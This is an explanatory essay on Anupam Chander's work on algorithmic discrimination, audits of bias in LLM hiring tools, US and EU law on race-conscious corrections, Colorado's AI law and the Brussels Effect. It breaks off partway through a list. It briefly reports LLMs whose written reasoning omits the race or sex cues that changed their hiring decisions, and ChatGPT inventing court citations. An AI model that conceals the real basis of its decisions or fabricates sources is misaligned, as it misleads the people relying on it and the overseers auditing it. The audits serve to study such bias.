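# Anupam Chander on algorithmic discrimination and the global politics of AI regulation

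## How neutral algorithms come to discriminate

Anupam Chander is a legal scholar who studies the regulation of new technologies. He is the Scott K. Ginsburg Professor of Law and Technology at Georgetown University, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and he sits on the board of ITIF, a technology policy think tank. According to his Georgetown Law biography, he previously practised law in New York and Hong Kong and held a chair at the University of California, Davis. In his writing on automated decisions, he asks how a program comes to treat people unequally by race or sex when nobody told it to, and what happens when governments' rules for such programs cross borders, either because other countries copy them or because they clash.

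Discrimination is the subject of Chander's *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), a review essay in the *Michigan Law Review*. He uses "algorithm" broadly, for any fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision, and even a sentencing manual counts. His thesis is that software is often more neutral than the person it replaces and discriminates anyway, because it learns from and works on a world full of discrimination. (A Google Research Award supported related research, as he discloses.)

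The argument depends on a distinction in US law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a manager throws out an application because the applicant is Black. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, as when a warehouse requires a university degree for packing boxes in a city where Black residents are less likely than white residents to hold one. A plaintiff has to prove a motive to show disparate treatment, but a disparate impact claim starts from results. US regulators assess those results with a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths" rule, which Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Under this rule, an employer has a problem if it selects one group at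 80% or less of the rate at which it selects another.

### Pasquale's black box

The book under review was *The Black Box Society* (2015) by Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland. Pasquale argues that decisions about credit, jobs, investments and even dating are increasingly made by systems the public cannot inspect. His "black box" is a system with visible inputs and outputs but hidden inner workings. Trade secret law protects the code, and companies rebuff outside requests to examine it. He compares the people inside these firms to the wearer of Plato's Ring of Gyges, whose invisibility invites bad behaviour, and everyone else to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who watch shadows and know nothing of those who cast them. He argues that this secrecy makes discrimination harder to prove and that automation gives decisions "a patina of inevitability", and he proposes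 openness as the main remedy.

Chander objects that the image of a black box leads people to look for the fault inside it and demand to see the code, which may not be at fault. He acknowledges that Pasquale's own position is subtler than the image. Pasquale does not accuse anyone of being a rogue programmer or a malign boss. He asks how much a firm must reveal, to whom and how fast, instead of demanding that everything be public. Pasquale also recognizes that the data can be at fault. He wants people to be able to check and correct the files companies keep on them, and he suggests that a company that ignores the discriminatory results of bad data might be guilty of "algorithmic negligence".

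After those concessions, Chander and Pasquale disagree mainly about emphasis. Chander was more combative in the prepublication abstract, which appeared in UC Davis School of Law's *Article of the Day* and promised to rebut Pasquale's central claim. In the published essay, he writes only that the black box frame "lends itself to a misdiagnosis".

### Six reasons to expect less bias from code

Chander gives six reasons for thinking that prejudice, conscious or not, is less likely to enter a program than a human decision.

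1. Much prejudice is unconscious. A programmer has to write out each step explicitly and document what it does, which leaves less room for a bias the programmer has not noticed.
2. Programmers who do want to discriminate have reason to hold back. Teams share, review and debug code, so a racist rule needs accomplices, and a hacker, a disgusted insider or a lawsuit may expose it later.
3. US authorities have investigated Google, Facebook, Apple and others for a long list of wrongs, including deceptive practices and privacy failures. Intentional race or sex discrimination is not on the list.
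4. The fair comparison is with people, and "the ultimate black box is the human mind". Committees keep selective minutes and promise one another secrecy. Newspaper editors have influenced elections too: the *New York Times* held back a story about warrantless eavesdropping until after the presidential vote of 2004.
5. People often stereotype because they lack information. An employer who cannot check criminal records may guess from race and sex. A program with a fuller picture of each applicant has less need to guess, though Chander adds that this outcome is "hardly inevitable".
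6. Institutions have turned to algorithms precisely because they distrusted human judgment. Facebook, accused of favouring liberal stories in its list of trending news, dismissed the editors and automated the list in 2016. (One article he cites for this carries a headline reporting that the algorithm immediately posted fake news.)

These arguments vary in strength. The third is weak, since Pasquale's complaint is that hidden discrimination escapes investigators. The first two assume that somebody writes the decision rule. In machine learning, people write a training procedure and the computer derives the rule from examples, so a colleague reviewing the code would find no prejudiced line. The fourth is the strongest, because it concerns the alternative to algorithms and does not depend on how the software works.

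Chander's longest illustration of the sixth reason is the federal sentencing guidelines, though he admits that they can be used to argue both for and against his point. Until the 1980s federal judges had wide discretion over sentences, and in 1976 Senator Edward Kennedy called the resulting disparities "a national scandal". In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write rules that would produce similar sentences for similar crimes. The guidelines are an algorithm on paper, now some 600 pages long, that gives a range of punishment based on the offence and features of the crime and the offender.

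Discrimination persisted under the sentencing guidelines of 1987. They followed a 100:1 ratio, counting a gram of crack cocaine as heavily as 100 grams of powder. Crack was more popular among Black users and powder among white users. The rule did not mention race, but even an unprejudiced judge who applied it faithfully would have punished Black defendants more heavily. The legal scholars Kate Stith and Steven Koh also worried that minorities were disadvantaged when judges could no longer weigh individual circumstances. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in 1977 had already warned of a similar problem, that considering an offender's education, family ties and work record might indirectly bring race into sentencing.

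The episode weakens the idea that rules cure bias. It also weakens the idea that secrecy causes bias, because the guidelines were as transparent as an algorithm can be, with the full text open to anyone, and they were still unfair.

### Viral discrimination

Chander uses the term "viral discrimination" to describe how existing social discrimination spreads into an algorithm's decisions through its data. His example is a college admissions office that has an algorithm choose its students, instructed to pick those who will do best in the job market.

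Discrimination can enter through the training data, the past cases from which the algorithm learns. If employers favour white graduates, the records will show white graduates doing better, and an algorithm built to predict success will learn to look for whatever marks those graduates out. Removing race from the files does little good if other entries reveal it. American housing and schools remain segregated in practice, so a home postcode or the name of a high school can serve as a proxy for race. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues call these "redundant encodings", because the same fact appears in the data more than once and deleting one copy leaves the others.

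Data can serve as a proxy for traits such as race or sex even when it seems unrelated to them. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a computer could infer such traits from the pages a person "likes" on Facebook. It correctly distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and Christians from Muslims in 82%.

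In the early 1970s, the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow explained how an employer with no personal hostility might still discriminate. The employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so it uses race, which it can observe, as a guide. Chander describes the reverse, in which an algorithm uses permitted facts to reconstruct a forbidden one, such as race. In Arrow's version of the employer model, discrimination also reinforces itself, because people who expect no reward for their education invest less in it, and data gathered afterwards will seem to prove the employers right.

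An algorithm can also come to discriminate through its operating data, the information it processes once in use. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for people's names online and found that African American-sounding names were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Google and the background-check firm Instant Checkmate denied having arranged this. One innocent explanation is that the system favours advertisements that attract more clicks, and users clicked on "arrest" more often when the name sounded Black, so the software reproduced their prejudices.

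That explanation remains a conjecture, and Pasquale reasonably replies that nobody can tell why the advertisements differed without access to the code and the data. Chander answers that people can know the results are skewed, and start correcting them, without knowing why. He bases his proposed remedy, algorithmic affirmative action, on this idea.

In Chander's view, viral discrimination is worse than the ordinary kind because it appears objective. An admissions office can say that a computer made the choice, and even publish the neutral code in its defence.

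### Can a hiring program tell race from a name?

Chander's benchmark for human prejudice is an experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg and others under Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a callback rate of 6.5%. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, recount that a stronger résumé helped candidates with white-sounding names substantially but did not help the others comparably. A later experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108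 large companies, found a smaller gap of 1.6 points.

Chander thought a computer was unlikely to share this bias. It would first have to infer race from a name, and he found it "hard to imagine" that programmers would teach it to do so, since such code would be devastating evidence in a discrimination trial. He therefore thought an algorithm would be less likely to discriminate than human resources staff when choosing which applicants to call back.

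The prediction is somewhat at odds with the later part of his own essay, where postcodes and Facebook pages reveal race without any programmer's help. Names turned out to reveal race too. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text in which names appear alongside ethnic and national labels. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voter files record self-reported race. Each sample held equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so blind guessing would score 25%. The best model scored about 84% in both states, and 83% in Florida from the name alone. The standard statistical method, which combines surnames with census data, scored 68%.

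*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that accuracy held up for people who registered after the models' training ended and for invented names, so the models were not just remembering the voter files. Comparisons with older tools need some care, because Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found that one model, Claude Haiku, labelled only half of the voters, and that an older tool did better when they let it also keep only its most confident half. But a screening program does not have to recognise every name to treat some applicants differently. When Gaebler and colleagues asked models for the race and sex of fictitious job applicants, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases.

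### Which way the models lean

So the premise was wrong. Whether the conclusion is also wrong depends on how the models use the guess. Researchers have tested this by repeating the résumé experiment on software.

The closest copy is by Gao and colleagues. They showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, and asked for a yes or no on offering a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, somewhat more than the employers in Kline's experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine leaned towards Black-sounding names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are statistically weak, and four showed no clear gap.

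Other audits of GPT-3.5 suggest that bias did not simply change direction between generations of models. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues summarise a test in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men and Black men 0.30 points lower than white men. With a pass mark of 80, that lowers Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues swapped the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and found that GPT-3.5 moderately favoured both women and minorities. Three teams tested versions of this model and got three different results, so the task and the material must matter as well as the model's age.

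Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they gave models a bare screening task and an instruction not to discriminate. Then they added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2% to 11% with the anti-bias instructions still in place. Removing the diversity language from Meta's company description made little difference.

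The researchers also replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because a college might signal things other than race, the researchers used a separate set of examples to locate the patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to race, and neutralised them. The advantage shrank sharply, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race and acting on it.

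Not all audits of hiring software find that it favours Black candidates. In a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, models ranked résumés against job descriptions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who use the study as the case study in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), report that the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

The most careful recent test found very little bias in either direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. They compared names by rating, by yes-or-no decision and by ranking, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after statistical correction. In hiring, Black-sounding names had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, and callback rates differed by 0.2 percentage points on a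 base of 56%. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured. Their bare prompts resemble the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks also found no bias, so the result does not establish how models behave inside a company's own system.

An audit's method can even create the appearance of discrimination. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared résumés in pairs without allowing ties, and one group's selection rate was 39% of another's, far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties.

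The evidence thus supports Chander's conclusion better than his premise. Recent chat models mostly do not reproduce the employers' preference for Emily over Lakisha, and when they do show a bias, it usually runs the other way. Yet a program that picks Jamal over an otherwise identical Greg is still sorting people by race. Because no one at the hiring company intended this, it does not fit neatly into either of the law's two categories. Courts are beginning to face such cases. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the screening-software company Workday must answer class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

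The audits also weaken Chander's first reason for trusting code, that it forces people to spell out what they are doing. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait. In this respect the model resembles the human mind, which Chander called the ultimate black box.

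Chander's account of infected data also does not explain why the models' bias so often favours minorities, when the text they learn from contains the opposite prejudice. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to remove bias. None of these audits tested this directly. If they are right, some of the bias comes from choices made inside the company, which is where Pasquale told people to look.

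Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) offers the best evidence for this explanation. All 19 models he tested rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable than people with white-sounding ones, by 3 points on average, though most also rated them as less self-disciplined. He then changed the dialect of short self-introductions from standard to African American English while keeping their content the same. All 19 models rated the writer as less hireable in African American English, by 30 points on average. Törnberg thinks developers corrected the cue that auditors check and left the others alone. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko's *What's in a Name?* (2024) reports results outside hiring that fit this interpretation. They asked models for advice on matters such as buying a car, and names associated with Black women got the worst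 outcomes.

Evidence on anonymised résumés is mixed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found that models in a Singapore test inferred ethnicity from the languages an applicant listed and sex from hobbies and activities, and favoured Chinese and white men. Chen and Xiao found that models could recover background from Australian résumés but barely changed their scores. Few people write a résumé in dialect, but the Texas teaching applications included transcripts of recorded interviews, which preserve the way a person talks even after an employer has deleted the name.

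## Algorithmic affirmative action and whether it is lawful

Removing race from the data will not make a program's decisions fair if the program can infer race from an address or a way of speaking. Chander therefore wants the people who build and run such programs to deliberately consider race and sex, so that they can find and correct for discrimination in the data. He calls this algorithmic affirmative action.

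Chander uses "affirmative action" in the broadest sense, not just to mean quotas. He borrows his definition from a Clinton administration review, which counted any effort to expand opportunity for women or minorities that takes membership in those groups into account. An employer with few Black staff can start addressing the problem before determining whether a biased recruiter or a narrow pool of applicants caused it.

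### Results instead of code

Chander has six objections to publishing an algorithm's code. People would game it, as Google fears spammers would if they knew exactly how it ranks pages. Publication could give away trade secrets. A person who knows how a lender's program works may still have no other lender to go to. Most people would lack the skill or time to understand the code. If the problem is in the data, innocent-looking code may help a company defend a discriminatory result. And when a system modifies itself, its own designers may not understand it. Google's engineers admitted this about RankBrain, a part of their search engine.

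The objection about choice applies equally to Chander's own proposal, since a table of approval rates would not give borrowers another lender either. The objection about data is the strongest because it follows directly from his account of how discrimination spreads. He makes an exception for governments that use an algorithm to make decisions crucial to a person's life. Due process then gives that person some claim to inspect the algorithm, and he thinks trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse.

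Chander wants "a transparency of inputs and outputs" rather than of the code. Developers would examine the training data for existing discrimination, test the program on new data, and keep reviewing its decisions once it is in use. Sometimes they would give the details to an independent certifier. If the results were skewed, they would change the design or stop automating the task. One company told the Federal Trade Commission that it had dropped applicants' addresses from its hiring algorithm for this reason, and Google switched off automatic completions for searches beginning "women should".

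An algorithm's results can reveal a disparity without showing how to fix it. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the employment law scholar Pauline Kim (2022) describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that chose patients for extra medical help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The designers had trained the program to predict medical spending, and Black patients use less care than white patients with the same needs. When the researchers made it predict chronic illness instead, it was about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially. Chander's method would have caught the disparity, but fixing it required knowing what the program was designed to predict.

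### Uber's hidden passengers

Chander's fullest example of a design change is Uber. Black passengers in American cities have long had trouble hailing taxis. Uber's app hid a passenger's photograph and destination until the driver had accepted the trip, so the driver could not refuse someone because of their appearance or destination. It also counted later cancellations against the driver. Chander cites Black journalists who found it easier to get an Uber than a taxi. He says the design is no panacea, since drivers could still cancel and passengers could give Black drivers worse ratings.

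Field experiments have since found that hiding passengers' identities until a driver accepts the ride reduces discrimination but doesn't eliminate it. Yanbo Ge and colleagues arranged about 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston, and in Boston Uber drivers cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with Black-sounding names. Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker ran an experiment on a large platform after it had removed passengers' names and photographs from the initial request. They found no remaining bias in which requests drivers accepted, but drivers still showed racial bias in cancelling once they could see the passenger's details. In Los Angeles, Anne Brown found that taxi drivers were 73% more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white ones, and that the racial gaps on Uber and Lyft were much smaller. Chander insists on comparing the platforms with taxis, and by that comparison the design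 helped a good deal. But it also shifted some of the discrimination from acceptances to cancellations, where only someone counting cancellations by race would find it.

### What a correction has to know

In an invented example of such counting, two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants for a job, and 500 in each group are qualified. A screening tool that never sees race selects 300 people from A, of whom 240 are qualified, and 180 from B, of whom 144 are qualified. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. A qualified applicant has a 48% chance of selection in group A and a 28.8% chance in group B. An employer who looks only at the people selected will miss this disparity, because 80% of them are qualified in both groups.

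Suppose the tool does this through postcodes. In group A, 800 applicants live in the north of the city and 200 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed. Past managers preferred northerners, so the tool learned to select 34% of applicants from the north and 14% from the south, regardless of group. It therefore selects 272 plus 28 people from A and 68 plus 112 from B, which gives the same totals of 300 and 180. The tool has no data on race for the employer to remove. If the employer removed the postcodes instead, the tool might learn much the same pattern from the names of schools.

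To raise B's selection rate to A's, the employer has to pick another 120 people from the 820 it rejected. If it picks them at random, about 52 will be qualified, and the qualified share of B's selected applicants will fall from 80% to 65%. To keep the share at 80%, 96 of the 120 must be qualified, which requires a better measure of merit than the tool provides. The employer also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, which is why Chander criticised a Californian proposal to stop the state collecting racial data. Finally, it needs evidence about the qualified people it turned away, which employers rarely have because they never see rejected applicants at work.

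Without that evidence the employer cannot even be sure what has gone wrong. If only 300 of B's applicants were qualified, the tool could have produced exactly the same selections:

| | Group A, 500 qualified | Group B, 500 qualified | Group B, 300 qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 80% | 80% |
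| Chance for a qualified applicant | 48% | 28.8% | 48% |
| Chance for an unqualified applicant | 12% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

In the last column, qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected, but the tool still fails the four-fifths rule. Whether the tool is unfair depends on the measure of fairness, and may also depend on why fewer of B's applicants were qualified.

### The COMPAS dispute

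A real dispute of this kind arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same whatever a defendant's race, since roughly six in ten of those who received one were rearrested.

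Both sides had their arithmetic right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that the conflict is unavoidable. Call *p* the share of a group that is truly positive (qualified, or going on to be rearrested), *v* the share of the program's positive calls that are correct, and *r* the share of true positives it catches. The share of true negatives that it wrongly marks as positive is then

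p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r.

If two groups have the same *v* and *r* but a different *p*, their rates of wrongful marking must differ, unless the program makes no wrong positive calls or catches nobody. In the table, *v* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.48 for both A and the smaller qualified pool in B, and the formula gives a wrongful marking rate of 12% for A and 5.1% for B. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in Broward County were rearrested, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

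Chander reports the dispute without taking a side and does not discuss the proofs. His own test is whether Black people or women are "receiving statistically worse results, given their relevant characteristics". The hard part is deciding which characteristics are relevant. If prior arrests are relevant, the program looks better, but police may have made more arrests in Black neighbourhoods for the same conduct, in which case the arrest record is itself a case of viral discrimination. This is a serious gap in a remedy that relies on designers to correct results, because they cannot determine from statistics alone which result would be correct.

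### Three answers to the legal objection

American designers also have to ask whether the law lets them use race at all. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) think courts would probably treat most of these corrections as affirmative action, and they see a serious risk that courts would strike them down. Their main concern is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. The Court did allow Michigan's law school to consider race as part of a "holistic" judgment of each applicant. An algorithm cannot leave the weight of race unspecified as that judgment did, because any weight it gives to race is a number. If a lender sets a lower credit-score cutoff for one racial group, so that people who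 would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, it is in effect awarding points by race.

Developers often compromise by using race to train a model but withholding it when the model evaluates new people. Ho and Xiang doubt that this is good enough. They imagine a technology company whose hiring model gives weight to optional computer science courses. Minority students have taken fewer, partly because they felt unwelcome, so the number of courses is a poor measure of how well they would do the job. The model can allow for this if it is given each applicant's race. Without that information, it rejects good candidates and is both less accurate and, by many definitions, less fair.

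Ho and Xiang propose a solution based on government-contract cases, in which the Court has allowed explicit racial adjustments when a public body has a "strong basis in evidence" that it helped cause the disparity and fits the remedy to the damage. If Michigan could show that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants 20 points behind on average, a 20-point correction would have a justification. Designers could use this test to decide how large a correction to make, which Chander does not explain. But the test is poorly suited to his main aim, which is to correct discrimination regardless of its source. His imaginary admissions office discriminates because employers elsewhere did, and Ho and Xiang admit that an institution would struggle to claim responsibility for bias in someone else's data.

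Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, takes up Chander's phrase and first considers whether the practice is lawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination. He imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for others, while a practical test does the reverse. The city still may not weight the two parts differently by race, because in 1991 Congress banned "race-norming", the practice of adjusting scores or cutoffs on employment tests by race. It is unsettled whether a program that reads job applications counts as such a test. According to Ho and Xiang, Bent concludes that the most plausible defence is to treat the adjustment for race as a voluntary affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court has allowed employers to adopt these plans when their workforce shows a "manifest imbalance",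 provided the plan is temporary and does not unnecessarily harm other employees.

Kim thinks both analyses start with the wrong question. A court should ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone before asking whether affirmative action law can excuse it. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. A developer who removes those ratings from the training data has acted with race in mind, but white applicants have no right to the advantage that the bad data gave them. Collecting more data on a poorly represented group, or choosing a fairer thing to predict, is equally acceptable in her view. She thinks it is probably unlawful to adjust scores by race or to select a fixed percentage from each group. Other cases, including some uses of race at the moment of prediction, fall in a grey area. She acknowledges that no court had yet ruled on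 the exact point.

Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. Kim argues that no single correct model exists before designers start thinking about race. They choose the data, the target and the method, and equally accurate models can pick different people, so an applicant cannot claim that a fairer model took away a place that was already theirs. This argument is persuasive while a tool is being designed, but less so once it has produced a list of names. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted. Ho and Xiang point out that the Court did not object to the exam's designers deliberately including extra minority firefighters when they studied the job.

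In the invented example, an employer who selects the top 300 in each group is taking a clear legal risk. One who discards the postcode, or retrains the tool on job performance instead of old managers' choices, is much safer legally. Most of Chander's own examples are of this safer kind. Uber, for instance, hid everyone's photograph, which did not favour Black passengers. Kim's complaint about the affirmative action label therefore applies to Chander too, because the label encourages courts to demand a special justification for steps that may need none.

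### American law since 2023

All three articles came out before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision removed most of what remained of the holistic approach, which Ho and Xiang had already thought useless for algorithms. It left their preferred route open in principle, because the majority still accepted race-based action to remedy specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. But within weeks, a federal court in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged when it admitted firms to a contracting programme.

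The decision did not concern private employers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court made it somewhat easier to sue them, ruling unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that majority-group plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII. Kim's distinction has held up better. In 2024 the Court declined to review a ruling that let a selective Virginia high school adopt race-neutral admissions rules, even though the school board had wanted a more diverse intake.

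The executive branch has moved against disparate impact, the doctrine that gives employers a legal reason to check their results. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the regulations that contained it. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to end such claims under the main credit discrimination law, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

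Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, as the case against Workday shows. An employer with a skewed hiring tool therefore risks a private lawsuit if it leaves the tool alone, and a different lawsuit, perhaps with the government's sympathy, if it corrects the tool in the wrong way.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to putting Chander's remedy into law. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice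 Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The government argued that the law itself violated equal protection. Its complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, said that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" developers to use race, sex and religion when they build models. Chander would accept the factual part of that claim, because he argues that nobody can correct for race without looking at it. Kim disputes the conclusion that this is unlawful discrimination. No court settled the question while the law stood. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). A federal proposal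 that July still singled out the old ban on algorithmic discrimination, Sequeira reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or home. After a refusal or similar setback, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role and how the person can find out what kinds of personal data it used. The person can correct factual errors, though not scores or predictions, and ask a human to reconsider where that is "commercially reasonable". Companies do not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets. Only the attorney general enforces these duties.

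The law provides a fair amount of transparency about inputs but very little about outputs. It doesn't require companies to compare their results by race or sex, and the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. A rejected applicant from group B could learn that the tool used her address and correct it if it was wrong, but she would not learn that the tool had selected 30% of one group and 18% of the other. The new act confirms that existing state discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, but a plaintiff would have to find the disparity herself.

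The state was still working out the details late in 2026, and issued revised draft rules on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to follow them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, while California's rules, which start on the same day, cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data.

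### Permission to look in Europe

EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on racial or ethnic origin, which makes it hard for European designers to run the checks that Chander recommends. In the United States, by contrast, collecting racial data is routine, and the legal danger comes from acting on it.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools. They may process this kind of sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected and record why it was needed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5)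 with an Article 4a, which would extend the permission to companies that use AI systems as well as those that supply them, and to systems outside the high-risk category.

The exception covers the use of the data, but EU equality law governs whether a provider may then give one group a lower cutoff. The Court of Justice has made a distinction in this area similar to the one between Michigan's two admissions systems. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were scarce. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual case.

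## What happens when other countries copy European digital rules

European data law reaches companies far outside Europe, and other governments often copy its text. Whether they should depends partly on how much AI rules need to vary from place to place. Chander opened *Global AI Meets National Law*, a 2023 talk in Seoul, with an example of a national regulator acting alone. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal information. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a privacy opt-out and an age check. Chander asked whether AI would need a passport and offered six theses.

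Developers should train AI for local circumstances before releasing it worldwide. Chander's example was Australia, where drivers hit kangaroos more than 16,000 times a year, a hazard that a car trained on European roads may not have encountered. Existing law already covers much of what AI does, so regulators often need to enforce it intelligently rather than seek new laws. AI companies should not be blamed for everything their users do, but dividing responsibility will be hard in cases like that of the lawyer who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hidden bias requires constant vigilance, for the reasons Chander gave in 2017. New rules should address risks that are actually new. Finally, AI needs a kill switch. He illustrated the need with the "paperclip apocalypse", a thought experiment in which a machine wrecks the world to make more paperclips.

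The slides give little reasoning for these theses and leave out who should control the kill switch. A government with the power to turn off AI services could use it against one that embarrasses it. Chander wrote about this kind of danger elsewhere in the same year.

In 2024, Chander and the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser commented on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which invoked the fate of humanity. Chander called the suit's central premise "fairly weak" because the company's founding commitments were so loosely worded.

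### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, a company that has to follow EU rules in Europe follows them everywhere, because one set of practices is cheaper than several. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law. Companies that already pay to comply sometimes lobby for this so that their local rivals have to pay too. Poorer countries may also find it easier to adopt a detailed European text than to write their own.

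Bradford thinks a jurisdiction can regulate the world in this way only if five conditions hold together:

- Its consumer market is too big for global companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the skill and resources to enforce their rules.
- Its politicians are willing to make the rules stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily leave. Investors can move their money to another country, but a company that wants European customers has to sell to them in Europe.
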